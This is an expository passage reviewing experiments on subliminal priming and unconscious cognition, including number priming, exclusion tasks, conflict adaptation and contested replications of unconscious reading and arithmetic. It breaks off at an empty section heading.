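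Dehaene and his colleagues first took their result as proof that the brain had processed the prime's meaning, because preparing the correct hand for a 6 seemed to require working out that 6 is larger than 5. But the experiment used only the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 9, as digits or words, and each served as both prime and target. People pressed a button for a visible 6 many times, so they might have linked its shape directly to that button.

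Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald found evidence for such links in 2000, when they asked people to sort words as pleasant or unpleasant. Masked words affected responses only if people had already sorted the same words when they were visible. The links could also attach to parts of words. After people had practised sorting "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant, the masked word "smile" pushed them towards "unpleasant". Markus Damian reported similar results in 2001 from a task in which people judged the size of objects.

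Naccache and Dehaene replied with an experiment that included primes people never saw in visible form. The targets were still 1, 4, 6 and 9, but the primes now included 2, 3, 7 and 8. The new numbers also caused priming, and a learned link between a shape and a button could not explain this.

The two groups then collaborated on *Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing* (Greenwald, Abrams and colleagues, 2003). They noted that the primes in Naccache and Dehaene's first experiment had been fairly visible, with a d′ of about 0.6, and made their own harder to see. Twenty-seven students judged whether two-digit numbers were above or below 55. If the visible numbers used the digits 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the primes used only 2, 3, 7 and 8. The d′ for seeing the primes was 0.09. The d′ for their effect on responses was 0.18, significantly above zero, so numbers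 the students had never practised influenced their responses.

Later experiments in the same paper also supported the other side. After people had repeatedly classified 73 as larger than 55, a masked 37 pushed them towards answering "larger", even though 37 is smaller than 55 and they had never practised with it. Depending on the task, people processed only the left digit of a masked number, only the right digit, or each digit separately.

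### The action-trigger account

*Mechanisms of subliminal response priming* (Kiesel, Kunde and Hoffmann, 2008) argues that people prepare for a task by bringing to mind the stimuli they expect, called action triggers, and assigning each one a response. Meaning matters at this stage, because people need to know that 3 is less than 5 to assign it to the correct button. Once a trial begins, the brain only has to check whether the incoming shape matches a trigger. The proposed explanation therefore requires neither learned links nor an unconscious judgement of size.

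On this account, Naccache and Dehaene's new primes worked because 2 and 3 lie between 1 and 4, so people who saw 1 and 4 would readily prepare for them too. Kiesel and colleagues describe three tests of the idea:

- **Range.** When the visible targets below 5 were 3 and 4, the numbers 1 and 2 caused almost no priming. They lie outside the range that people had come to expect.
- **Number of targets.** People judged whether objects were larger or smaller than a football. With only four target words, new words did not work as primes. With forty, they did, presumably because people expected more variety.
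- **Notation.** People who saw only digits as targets responded to new digits used as primes, but not to number words. For people who saw only number words, the reverse was true.

If the brain worked out the size of every hidden number or object, priming should have occurred in all these conditions. The joint experiment with two-digit numbers does not refute the account either, because people who see many numbers between 11 and 99 might prepare for the whole range.

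A better test is whether priming depends on the distance between two numbers that require the same button press. Dehaene reports that people respond to a 9 fastest after a hidden 9, and progressively more slowly after an 8, a 7 and a 6. Motor preparation cannot explain this, because all four primes prepare the same hand. People also respond faster to a repeated number even when it changes from a word to a digit, so the advantage doesn't come only from repeating a shape. Repetition reduces activity in a part of the parietal cortex that processes quantity.

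However, Kunde, Kiesel and Hoffmann (2005) found no effect of numerical distance in their own experiments. They were responding to Filip Van Opstal, Bert Reynvoet and Tom Verguts, who had challenged the notation result. Van Opstal's group found that primes in an unexpected notation can affect responses if the masks are hash symbols instead of letters, and suggested that letter masks interfere with processing the prime's meaning.

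*Mechanisms of masked priming* (Van den Bussche, Van Den Noortgate and Reynvoet, 2009), a meta-analysis of such experiments, found priming even where learned links between stimuli and responses could not fully explain it. Priming was stronger where people could form such links. *Neuroscientific Evidence for Processing Without Awareness* (Mudrik and Deouell, 2022) reviewed brain recordings and found initial support for unconscious processing of words, possibly including their meaning.

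So meaning probably contributes, at least for symbols as familiar as digits, but preparation and practice seem to account for much of the usual effect. The meta-analysis also depends on how well the original researchers hid their primes. *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming* (2025) examined studies of hidden grammatical information and found that people could detect the supposedly subliminal words better than chance, and that the visibility tests were often too weak to reveal this.

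### How quickly the effect fades

In *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996) measured how long a masked word influences responses. People sorted target words as pleasant or unpleasant, or target names as male or female. They had to respond within a set period, initially 383 to 517 milliseconds after the target appeared, which caused many mistakes. The researchers measured priming by how often people chose the masked word's category.

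The hidden words, or primes, appeared for 50 milliseconds. They had a strong effect when the target appeared 67 milliseconds after the prime began, but only a weak one when this gap was longer than about 100 milliseconds. When the researchers made the words visible by replacing the masks with blanks, priming stayed strong at gaps of up to 400 milliseconds. Almost all earlier studies of subliminal priming had used gaps of more than 250 milliseconds, which may explain why so many attempts to reproduce the effect had failed.

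To estimate priming without awareness, the researchers plotted each person's priming against their ability to see the primes. They fitted a line to the points and used it to predict how much priming someone would show if they couldn't see the primes at all. The prediction was above zero for primes lasting 17, 33 and 50 milliseconds. This method uses everyone's data, so it avoids selecting people who seem unaware. But random error in the visibility scores flattens the line, which can make the predicted priming too high.

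The rapid fading fits the workspace theory's prediction that information must be conscious to stay active for long. But no mask followed the visible words, and Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge that a mask might make a visible word's effect fade quickly too.

### Attention and the current task

In most priming experiments the target appears at a predictable moment, and people concentrate on that moment. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002), in *Unconscious Masked Priming Depends on Temporal Attention*, tested whether this concentration strengthens priming by hidden numbers. On the trials they analysed, they kept the time from prime to target at 100 milliseconds and varied only how well people could predict when the target would appear. Each of the three experiments had twelve participants.

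| How people could predict the target | Priming when they could | Priming when they could not |
|---|---|---|
| It always appeared at the same time | 19 ms | none detected |
| A green square appeared just before it | 13.5 ms | 0.7 ms |
| The word "early" or "late", usually correct, told them when to expect it | 14.4 ms | 2.5 ms |

People also responded more slowly when they could not predict the target, so the prime's effect might have faded before they pressed a button. To check, Naccache and colleagues compared the slower half of the responses to predictable targets with the faster half of the responses to unpredictable ones. Priming was still larger for predictable targets (16.4 milliseconds) than for unpredictable ones (3.8 milliseconds), so slower responses could not explain the loss of priming.

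Other researchers have found that unattended words can affect the brain, for instance during the attentional blink. Naccache and colleagues suggest that those words were less degraded than heavily masked numbers, which may need attention to have any measurable effect.

Priming also depends on what people are trying to do. Mark Klinger and colleagues found that hidden pleasant and unpleasant words affected responses when people were sorting words by emotional tone, but not when they were deciding whether strings of letters were real words. This suggests that hidden words don't automatically activate everything related to their meaning.

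These findings undermine the older view that unconscious processing is automatic, meaning independent of a person's goals. When someone consciously prepares for a task and focuses attention on a particular moment, both can enhance the processing of a hidden stimulus.

### Do averages hide opposite effects?

Researchers normally average the priming effect across people. If a hidden prime speeds up some people's responses and slows down others', the average could be close to zero even though the prime affects everyone. This is plausible because congruent primes slow responses instead of speeding them up with certain masks and timings.

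Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, looked for such hidden effects. One of their tests randomly splits each person's trials in half, checks whether the effect goes in the same direction in both halves, and repeats this 500 times. If the prime slows someone's responses, the direction should usually match, whereas chance differences should match only about half the time. The researchers compare the result with what they get after shuffling the "congruent" and "incongruent" labels.

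They first tried the test on simulated data in which primes affected all 15 people, but in different directions. A standard analysis of the average found no effect, while the halves agreed 92% of the time and the new test detected the effect.

They then applied this test and four others to 26 nonsignificant results from eight studies of unconscious processing, with 470 participants. Three of the tests found no hidden effects. The other two each flagged two results, with one in common, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. So opposite effects in different people probably do not explain most of these null results.

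For comparison, the researchers examined 136 nonsignificant results from other areas of psychology. One of their two new tests detected hidden effects in 62% of them and the other in 69%. Most of these results came from studies of confidence, which makes the contrast less striking. Many people in those studies were consistently more confident when giving one of two answers, perhaps only because of which finger they used. Among 15 other results, mainly on visual search and attention, one test detected hidden effects in five and the other in six.

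The 26 results came only from studies with openly available data, and many were too small to detect weak effects reliably. Yaron and colleagues calculated that a hidden effect in even an eighth of the datasets should still have produced more positive findings. They excluded studies with a significant average effect, so their analysis does not cast doubt on the priming effects that researchers have already found.

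### Influence and use

Persuh (2018) argues in *The Fata Morgana of Unconscious Perception* that priming is too limited to count as perception, even if masking works perfectly. Persuh holds that perception must make information available to the person as a whole for guiding action. Suppose an experimenter tells someone to carry out whatever command appears on a screen. The person will stand up if the word STAND is visible, but nobody expects them to clap if the word CLAP is masked, and Persuh knows of no evidence that they would. Researchers instead find small changes in speed and accuracy in highly restricted tasks.

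Persuh compares masking to a mutation that stops a bacterium from forming a spore. Some earlier steps still occur, but biologists don't describe them as a special kind of spore formation. Persuh suggests that priming similarly reveals what remains of visual processing after a mask has interrupted it.

The small size of the effects only weakly supports this view. In Zerweck and colleagues' experiments, response times revealed less about the primes than people's direct answers did even when the primes were clearly visible, so a small priming effect does not mean that people processed little information about the prime. When Greenwald and colleagues put people under time pressure, hidden words even changed which button they pressed.

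Persuh's point about the restricted tasks is stronger. In all these experiments, the visible target prompts the response, and people have already decided what each button means. The hidden prime can make one response faster or more likely, but this does not show that people can use the information for their own purposes, such as answering a different question or deciding to ignore it. Visible primes also influence people who are trying to respond only to the target, so priming alone cannot show what consciousness adds. To find that out, researchers need tasks in which people must do something other than what the hidden stimulus prompts.

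## Acting against an unseen stimulus and adapting to it

In most priming experiments, seen and unseen primes bias people towards the same response, and seen primes have a larger effect. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of consciousness, because masking also weakens the brain's response to the prime. Some researchers therefore use tasks in which noticing a stimulus should lead people to give the opposite of the response it primes. If people give the primed response only when they don't see the stimulus, a difference in the strength of the brain's response is a less convincing explanation.

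These tasks also reduce the problem of participants glimpsing the stimulus without the experimenter knowing. Anyone who sees the stimulus should respond the opposite way, so glimpses would make an apparent unconscious effect smaller.

### Any word but that one

In the exclusion task, people must avoid a word that has just appeared. Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, report results from 20 students. A trial ran like this:

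1. A fixation point marked the centre of the screen for two seconds.
2. A word appeared for 50 milliseconds as the first mask.
3. The critical word, say "table", replaced it for either 50 or 500 milliseconds.
4. Another word covered it for 500 milliseconds.
5. After a blank half second, a stem such as "tab__" appeared, and the student had 7.5 seconds to say a five-letter word that fitted it.

In one block of trials, students had to complete the stem with a word from the sequence if they could. In the other, they had to use a word that wasn't in the sequence, such as "taboo". If they had seen no word that fitted, they gave the first one that came to mind. On some trials the critical word didn't fit the stem, and students still gave the target answer 34% of the time, which is the baseline.

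| Critical word shown for | Said it when told to use it | Said it when told to avoid it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 63% | 50% | 34% |
| 500 ms | 96% | 10% | 34% |

Students usually managed to avoid the word after the long exposure, but after the short one they said it more often than if it had never appeared. Seeing the word cannot explain this increase, because it should have made them say the word less often. The students also understood the instruction, since they followed it well after the long exposure.

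Merikle, Joordens and Stolz (1995), in *Measuring the Relative Magnitude of Unconscious Influences*, found the same pattern with a single masked word. People used the word more often than baseline at short exposures and less often at long ones. The researchers proposed the task as an alternative to proving that awareness was completely absent, because it shows whether conscious or unconscious influence is greater.

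Divided attention can produce the same failure as masking. In later experiments, Debner and Jacoby put a digit on each side of the critical word. Students who ignored the digits could avoid the word, but those who had to add them said it more often than baseline. In Dehaene's terms, lack of attention may have left the word preconscious, and the word then affected the answer much as a subliminal one does.

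### Separating the two influences

Some students presumably saw the word on some of the short trials and avoided it, so the 50% figure understates the unconscious influence. Debner and Jacoby correct for this by combining the two instructions. Let C be the probability that a student consciously perceives the word, and U the probability that the word comes out as an answer when the student does not. Then

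told to use the word: C + U(1 − C)

told to avoid it: U(1 − C).

Subtracting the second from the first gives C. For the short exposure, C = 0.63 − 0.50 = 0.13, and U = 0.50/0.87 ≈ 0.57. Debner and Jacoby calculated the values for each student separately and obtained averages of 0.10 for C and 0.58 for U. They left out six students whose perfect scores at the long exposure would have meant dividing by zero. U includes the 34% of cases in which the word would have come to mind anyway, so the unseen word added about 0.24.

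A conventional test would have overestimated how many words the students saw, because much of what looked like seeing was guessing guided by unconscious information. Students told to use the word said it 29 percentage points more often than the baseline, which a researcher might take to mean that they had seen 29% of the words. If they had, and if nothing unconscious had affected them, they would have said the word less often than the baseline when told to avoid it, but they did not.

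The equations assume that the two influences are independent. In support of this, Debner and Jacoby found that dividing attention lowered C but left U unchanged. The equations also assume that anyone who sees the word will avoid it, and critics have concentrated on that assumption.

### Unseen, or seen but not trusted?

Suppose a student has a faint impression of "table" but isn't sure. The instructions allow any word that comes to mind if the student saw nothing, and "table" is already in mind. The student might say "table" because they need strong evidence before they count a word as seen, like the cautious viewer in the signal-detection example.

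Bengson and Hutchison tested this in *Variability in response criteria affects estimates of conscious identification* (2007), using a version of the task that depends on meaning. After a masked word such as "cash", people had to complete "mo__" with a word unrelated to it, so "money" was wrong. They also had to report the masked word if they saw it. When the word appeared for 38 milliseconds, they named it correctly on 16% of trials.

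On the remaining trials, people gave the related word slightly more often than when no word had appeared. The increase was a significant 2.8 percentage points when the researchers averaged the results by word, but a nonsignificant 2.0 when they averaged by person. It was 8 points among the third of participants who reported the fewest masked words, and there was no increase among the third who reported the most. Those who reported the most also named more words that had not appeared, which suggests that they needed less evidence before reporting a word.

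Bengson and Hutchison then asked a new group to guess the masked word on every trial. Correct reports rose to 21%, and the exclusion failure disappeared. The same happened in a third group, who had to report any information they saw and rate their confidence. Reports they called pure guesses were right 24% of the time, compared with 32% when they were unsure and 78% when they were very sure. Bengson and Hutchison conclude that people in the first group had conscious but uncertain information, which they neither reported nor acted on.

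One reply, based on Debner and Jacoby's argument about guessing, is that if unconscious information guides guesses, asking people to guess and excluding the trials they get right also excludes trials on which the word had an unconscious effect. The link between confidence and accuracy suggests people were often partly aware of the word, but on about a quarter of the trials they called pure guesses, they still picked it out of their whole vocabulary.

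The two effects also differ in size. Bengson and Hutchison eliminated an increase of 2.8 points in words related to the masked one, whereas Debner and Jacoby found an increase of 16 points in the masked word itself. In Bengson and Hutchison's first experiment, people gave the related word on 18% of all short trials, as often as with no masked word. The increase appeared only after they removed the trials with correct reports, but Debner and Jacoby found theirs without such selection.

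An unseen word can also influence the original task more easily because it shares letters with the stem. "Table" and "tab__" have three letters in common, which might help people complete the stem even if the word's meaning plays no part. Hutchison et al. (2004) examined whether such priming depends on whole words or on parts of them.

Other evidence supports the critics. Troy Visser and Philip Merikle found in 1999 that people exclude words better when they are highly motivated, as one would expect if some failures reflect a choice. But motivated people may also look harder and see more. Fisk and Haase (2007), in *Exclusion Failure Does Not Demonstrate Unconscious Perception*, reproduced the failures at short exposures but not the successful avoidance at long ones. They also found that people who made exclusion errors could discriminate the flashed word from alternatives. This weakens any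 claim that people had no information about the word, but both sides expect some discrimination if unconscious information can guide choices.

In the binary version of the exclusion task, there are only two possible answers, and people must give the one that did not appear. Someone with even a weak hunch that the stimulus was A has every reason to answer B, since they must answer anyway and don't have to search for another word. If people consistently named the stimulus that did appear, it would therefore be hard to attribute their answers to a strict criterion. Persaud and McLeod (2014), in *Demonstrations of subconscious processing with the binary exclusion task*, defend the task as a sensitive and immediate measure of awareness. Researchers have also used exclusion tests with a blindsight patient and a language model.

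The dispute matters for functional accounts of consciousness because it bears on whether people had access to the information. They did if they could have used a faint impression to avoid the word but decided not to trust it. If they could not have used it, the word influenced what they said without their having access to it. Ordinary exclusion failures probably include both cases, but Debner and Jacoby's effect is large enough that caution is unlikely to explain all of them.

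### When a word predicts its opposite

The experiment with GREEN and RED, in which the word usually named the wrong colour, also produced opposite effects, although the experimenters did not tell people to avoid anything. Merikle and Joordens (1997), in *Parallels between Perception without Attention and Perception without Awareness*, repeated it with the word's duration and its distance from the colour held constant.

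All 32 students saw a grey word for 33 milliseconds. For half of them, a grey row of ampersands masked the word immediately. For the others, the screen stayed blank for 133 milliseconds before the mask, which left time to read the word. About 300 milliseconds after the word first appeared, a row of seven ampersands appeared in red or green.

Students with the immediate mask responded faster when word and colour matched, while those with the delayed mask responded faster when word and colour did not match. Both differences were significant. Error rates followed the same pattern. Students with the immediate mask made errors on 2.3% of matches and 3.2% of mismatches, compared with 6.5% and 3.6% for those with the delayed mask.

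Merikle and Joordens chose the shorter timing because Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle had found in the 1980s that most people report no awareness of a word masked so quickly. Some students may still have glimpsed the word, but that should have helped them use the rule and made the two groups more alike.

In a second experiment, the word appeared for 300 milliseconds without a mask. Half the students also listened to spoken digits and counted how often three odd numbers came in a row. These students responded faster on matches, like the students who could not see the word, while those without the extra task used the rule. Merikle and Joordens infer that attention and visibility affect the same process, awareness of the word. But someone counting digits might see the word clearly and have too little attention left to work out what it predicts, so this experiment is weaker evidence about awareness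 than the one with masks.

A similar reversal occurs when people judge whether a word is familiar. Larry Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse discovered it in 1989, and Merikle and Joordens reproduced it. People studied a list of words, then decided whether each test word had been on it. Just before each test word, either the same word or a different one flashed between masks. When the flash lasted 57 milliseconds, people mistook a new test word for one on the list more often if the flashed word was the same than if it was different. When the flash lasted 114 milliseconds, they made this mistake less often if the word was the same. The usual explanation is that flashing the same word makes the test word feel familiar in both cases. People attribute this feeling to the flash if they noticed it, and to the earlier list if they didn't.

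Opposite effects don't prove that the brain has separate conscious and unconscious systems. Merikle and Joordens themselves suggest a model in which visibility and attention both change a single quantity, the activation of a word in memory. Once activation passes a certain level, the person becomes aware of the word and can use it to guide intentional action. Stronger activation could therefore reverse behaviour by making this intentional use possible. This fits the workspace theory's idea of ignition, but other theories with a threshold can also explain the reversal.

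### Adjusting after an unseen conflict

Avoiding a word and exploiting a rule both require people to use a stimulus to adjust their behavior to a goal. Psychologists call this cognitive control. Workspace theory predicts that an unseen stimulus cannot start it.

Conflict adaptation can be used to test whether people adjust to a stimulus they did not see. After an incongruent trial, the next prime affects people less, as though they had begun to concentrate on the target or ignore the prime. In 2003 Wilfried Kunde found this adaptation with visible primes but not with masked ones. In 2010 Simon van Gaal and colleagues reported it with both kinds of prime, after shortening the time between trials and removing a warning sound. They thought that the longer gaps in Kunde's experiment had allowed the weak trace of the masked prime to fade.

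Van Gaal's group had made primes visible or invisible by changing their timing, which also changed how much conflict they caused. Desender, Van Lierde and Van den Bussche (2013), in *Comparing Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Adaptation*, kept the timing constant. Their 56 participants pressed one key for a 1 and another for a 9. A prime (1, 9 or a neutral X) appeared for 33 milliseconds, followed by a mask or a blank screen for 67 milliseconds. Everyone did the masked trials first, before learning that there were primes.

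| Prime | Priming after a congruent trial | Priming after an incongruent trial | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 109 ms | 83 ms | 26 ms |
| Masked | 20 ms | 8 ms | 12 ms |

The extra errors caused by an incongruent prime also fell after conflict, from 12.5 to 6.7 percentage points for visible primes and from 2.7 to about 0.1 for masked ones.

Conflict reduced priming by a larger absolute amount when the primes were visible, though the difference just missed significance. But it reduced masked priming by 60% and visible priming by only about a quarter. Desender and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd. Visible primes caused far more conflict, so if people were adapting to conflict, the adjustment should have been much larger too.

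Repeating a digit or key press from one trial to the next could also change responses. When the researchers removed trials with such repetitions, reductions of 26 and 11 milliseconds remained, but with only two digits and two keys they could not rule out every kind of repetition. The adaptation did not depend on how fast people responded, which counts against the alternative explanation that masked primes fade before people make slow responses.

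A more serious possibility is that people consciously noticed when a trial felt difficult, even if they didn't know why, and concentrated harder on the trial that followed. The unseen prime would then have affected control only through a conscious feeling, which workspace theory allows.

The masked primes may not have been fully unseen either. Participants identified them with a small average d′ of 0.20, which was significantly above zero. When Desender and colleagues kept only the half of participants with the lowest scores, they still found an adaptation effect of 20 milliseconds. But David Shanks has warned about this kind of selection. The awareness test had just 40 trials, and the selected group's average d′ was −0.15, significantly worse than guessing. Seeing a prime poorly does not normally push someone's score below chance, so the researchers had probably selected people partly because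 they guessed unluckily.

Some experiments seem to show adaptation after a masked conflict, but the effect is fragile. Desender and colleagues mention another study that matched the timing of seen and unseen primes and found adaptation only to the seen ones. They suspect that asking about the prime after every trial disrupted its weak effect. Findings from brain recordings also conflict. Some researchers found that unseen stimuli changed activity in the middle of the prefrontal cortex, a region that responds to conflict, while Dehaene's group found in 2003 that masked primes activated it whether or not they conflicted with the target.

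### Unseen signals to stop or to change task

An unseen signal may also make people withhold a response, though stopping seems even more dependent on deliberate control. In a 2008 experiment by van Gaal and colleagues, people had to respond to a visual signal unless a "no-go" signal came before it. On some trials, metacontrast masking hid the no-go signal. According to Rahnev et al. (2012), the hidden signal slowed people's responses, made them withhold more of them, and produced activity in the prefrontal cortex.

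This shows that an unseen stimulus can affect more than which button people press. But participants had already learned to stop when they saw the signal, so the hidden version could activate a response they had prepared in advance. Unconscious priming of a left- or right-hand response works in much the same way. The result is evidence against the idea that unseen signals never reach prefrontal areas, but it doesn't clearly count against the idea that conscious preparation determines their effect there.

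The same problem arises with cues that tell people which task to do. *Momentary Conscious Pairing Eliminates Unconscious-Stimulus Influences on Task Selection* (Zhou and Davis, 2012) describes an experiment in which Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham used a visible square or diamond to tell people which of two judgements to make about a word. A hidden square or diamond came shortly before the visible one. People responded faster when both shapes called for the same task. In 2011 Heiko Reuss and colleagues found that hidden shapes could also bias people's choice of task when they were free to do either.

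In both studies, people knew what the shapes meant. Zhou and Davis tried to remove this knowledge. Twenty people did one of two tasks with each word, judging either whether it named a concrete object or whether it had two syllables. A high or low tone told them which task to do. Before each tone, a masked square or diamond appeared for 9 milliseconds to one side of the screen. During 192 learning trials, each shape always preceded the same task, but nobody told the participants this. In the test, either shape could precede either task. People still responded significantly faster when a shape came before its old task. When asked afterwards to identify the shapes, they scored a d′ of 0.02, where 0 is chance.

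This result is harder for workspace theory to explain, because people had never consciously decided what the shapes meant. But the tone always gave the actual instruction, so the hidden shape may have made people quicker to prepare or carry out a task without determining which task they did. Reuss's results on free choice come closer to showing unconscious selection, though the shapes used there had meanings that people had learned consciously.

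After the learning phase, Zhou and Davis also showed one group each shape clearly on two trials, followed by its usual task. In the later test, the hidden shapes no longer affected how fast this group responded, even though the extra trials should have strengthened the association. Another group saw the shapes just as clearly but didn't do the task, and the hidden shapes still affected their response speed. The two groups differed significantly.

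Zhou and Davis suggest that the brain protects conscious choices from irrelevant outside influences once it has linked a visible stimulus to a task. This would be another case in which seeing a stimulus does more than strengthen its unconscious effect. However, each group had only 20 people, and the proposed protection does not always work. When the researchers told 12 people which shape predicted which task, the hidden shapes affected responses again despite the visible trials.

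### Shifting attention to an unseen target

Good control also means adapting when an expectation is wrong. Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson (2025), in *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, tested whether people could do this for a target they did not see. A cue that was always visible showed 27 participants whether to look for a circle or a diamond, and which side to expect it on. The target then appeared on the left or right, at one of three heights, with the other shape on the opposite side as a distractor. The cue was usually right about the side.

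On most trials, continuous flash suppression hid both shapes. Three to five seconds later, a line marked one of the heights, and people said whether the target had been there, guessing if they had seen nothing. They then rated what they had seen, and the researchers analysed only the hidden trials that people rated as no experience.

| Target | d′ when the cue was right | d′ when the cue was wrong |
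|---|---|---|
| Seen | 3.19 | 2.32 |
| Unseen | 0.15 | −0.07 |

For an unbiased person, a d′ of 0.15 means about 53% correct answers. That was significantly better than chance, so people retained a little information about unseen targets on the expected side, but they retained no detectable information about those on the other side. When people saw the target, a wrong cue lowered their performance, but they still did well, presumably because they could move their attention to the other side.

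Brain scans showed slightly more prefrontal activity after hidden shapes than when no shape was shown. The activity did not differ significantly between right and wrong cues, and the parietal area that responded when people redirected attention to seen targets showed no detectable response to unseen ones. Pedale and colleagues interpret this as an attempt at control that was too weak to move attention. They acknowledge that the prefrontal results would not be significant after correction for multiple tests and that the study relied on people's reports of what they saw.

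The behavioural result also barely separates the effect of awareness from that of signal strength. A wrong cue reduced d′ for seen targets by about 27%. The same proportional reduction for unseen targets would lower their d′ from 0.15 to about 0.11. The measured value was −0.07, but given the variation between participants, its margin of error extends up to about 0.10. The data therefore only just favour a failure to shift attention over the same proportional reduction in a much weaker signal.

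## Combining and reasoning with unseen information

In the experiments described so far, an unseen stimulus had to influence only one step, such as choosing a button or withholding a response. Reasoning takes at least two steps, with the result of one feeding into the next. Dehaene and Naccache predicted in 2001 that people can combine operations in a new way only when they are conscious of the information. For example, in the workspace theory, adding and comparing are separate processes, and no existing pathway passes the result of one to the other, so a sum must enter the workspace before the comparison can use it.

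### Add two, then compare with five

Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, tested this with simple arithmetic. Participants added two to a digit or subtracted two from it, then compared the result with five. For example, someone who saw a 4 and had to add two should get 6 and answer "larger". Someone who skipped the addition would answer "smaller".

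The comparison seemed to start before the addition had finished, and at first it used the original digit instead of the sum. With a 4, people would initially lean towards the wrong answer and then have to overcome that tendency. Sackur and Dehaene call chaining slow, effortful and imperfect.

They also hid the digit and had people choose an answer anyway. People could perform either operation on the unseen digit, but they could not chain the two. In *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill treat this as a routing problem, because the brain has to send the output of one operation to another that does not normally receive it.

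A weak signal could produce the same result. Suppose each step has two possible outcomes and comes out right 60% of the time when the digit is hidden, independently of the other step. The final answer is right if both steps are right or both are wrong, so its accuracy is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

By Yaron and colleagues' method, a test would need more than 5,000 trials to detect an accuracy of 52%. So a researcher could easily find that each step works but the chain fails, even if consciousness plays no special part in chaining. With a visible digit and 95% accuracy at each step, the chain would still be right about 90% of the time.

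This objection depends on where the errors arise. Suppose the mask only makes the digit hard to identify, and people add and compare reliably once they have identified it. The chain should then be nearly as accurate as a single step, because people need to identify the digit only once. In that case, the chain's failure would be good evidence for the workspace theory.

In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) had people do two quick tasks in a row. People were slower, and their response times varied more, when the tasks formed a chain than when they were independent. Comparing single with chained operations therefore also means comparing an easier task with a harder one.

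### The "Yes It Can" thesis

In 2013 the psychologist Ran Hassin proposed the "Yes It Can" principle, which contradicts the workspace prediction. It holds that unconscious processes can perform every basic high-level function that conscious processes can. Goldstein and Hassin conclude that researchers should stop looking for the one function that only consciousness can perform, as Rothkirch, Overgaard and Hesselmann report in *Transitions between Consciousness and Unconsciousness* (2018).

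The thesis is about what unconscious processes can do, not what they usually do, so one solid positive result is enough to establish it for any given function. A failure to find an effect may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong conditions. This makes the thesis hard to refute, so the case for it depends heavily on how reliable the positive results are.

Critics often answer Hassin by citing functions that seem, almost by definition, to need consciousness. Hesselmann and Moors (2015), in *Definitely maybe*, accept that reading and doing effortful arithmetic unconsciously would be a particularly strong test. Hassin's group chose continuous flash suppression for this test because masking could not hide a sentence or a sum for long enough.

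### Hidden phrases and hidden sums

In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) first tested reading. They hid short phrases with flash suppression, and people pressed a key as soon as any part of a phrase became visible. Odd phrases such as "I ironed coffee" took 939 milliseconds on average to appear, compared with 959 for ordinary ones such as "I ironed clothes". Phrases like "the bench ate a zebra" also appeared 49 milliseconds sooner than sensible ones. No single word in "I ironed coffee" is odd, so the difference suggests that people combined the words before seeing them.

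In two further experiments, phrases with an unpleasant meaning, such as "black eye", appeared sooner than neutral ones. The researchers had chosen phrases whose unpleasantness did not come from the separate words.

People can press the key only once they have begun to see something, so part of the difference could have arisen after the phrase became visible. Sklar and colleagues checked for this by showing the same phrases without suppression. People located odd and ordinary phrases equally fast, and unpleasantness made no difference, which makes a conscious effect less likely. The check doesn't rule one out, because a fully visible phrase appears all at once, whereas a suppressed one may emerge in fragments, giving people time to react to a word or two before they press the key.

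The arithmetic experiments used priming instead. A sum such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" was shown for 1.7 or 2 seconds but hidden from awareness, then a visible number appeared and people read it aloud. They were faster when the number was the answer to the hidden sum. Sklar and colleagues estimated an advantage of about 15 milliseconds for someone who could not identify the sums at all. A second experiment found the same effect with exposures of 1 and 1.3 seconds. These times are surprisingly short, since people in a pilot study took more than two seconds on average to solve visible subtractions.

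Hidden additions had no effect in either experiment, although people find them easier than subtractions. Sklar and colleagues first suggested that people had solved the additions early and the answers had faded, but shorter exposures did not produce an effect either. They then used easier sums and a different task. After a hidden "8 + 7 =", people judged whether a visible statement such as "9 + 6 = 15" was correct. They made errors on 3.2% of trials when the hidden sum had the same answer and on 4.4% when it did not. Sklar and colleagues left it to future research to determine when unconscious addition works.

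### Reanalyses and replications

The arithmetic experiments excluded everyone who identified the hidden sums better than chance or reported seeing them. David Shanks's 2017 paper *Regressive research* describes the dangers of such selection, using one of these experiments as an example. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin replied in 2021 that Shanks had overestimated the problem. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* responds to their reply.

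Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann obtained the original data and reanalysed it. Moors told Retraction Watch (*Can we do math unconsciously?*, 2017) that the evidence was much weaker than they had thought. The subtraction results alone slightly favoured a priming effect, but the addition and subtraction results together slightly favoured no effect. Moors and Hesselmann also looked for an effect of numerical distance, in which a hidden sum whose answer is 2 would speed the response to 3 more than the response to 8, as a hidden digit 2 does. They found no sign of this.

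Andrew Karpinski and others tried to repeat the experiment with 94 people and first reported the reverse of the original pattern, priming by addition but not by subtraction. They later found an error in how they had averaged the response times. According to Retraction Watch, the corrected data showed no unconscious arithmetic, and the journal retracted the paper. *A direct replication* (Karpinski, Briggs and Yale, 2019) then reported weak evidence for unconscious subtraction, again with 94 people. If these were the same participants, researchers have drawn three different conclusions from one set of data, which suggests that any effect is too small to appear consistently across ordinary choices about analysis.

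The evidence from reading is weaker. *The importance of awareness for understanding language* (Rabagliati et al., 2018) reports ten large studies that found no evidence that people understood suppressed phrases, or even single words. Simpler factors, such as sentence length and whether people knew the alphabet, did have an effect. The researchers' simulations also showed that common rules for discarding extreme data can raise the false-positive rate above the usual 5%, because a few suppressed phrases take very long to appear.

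Given the failure with single words, these studies cannot show that combining meanings is the step that needs consciousness. If flash suppression keeps the brain from extracting the meaning of "coffee", there is nothing to combine with "ironed". The results do undermine the evidence for unconscious reading. Masked words and digits would be a better test of combination, since there is some evidence that people process their meaning.

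### A hidden instruction to add

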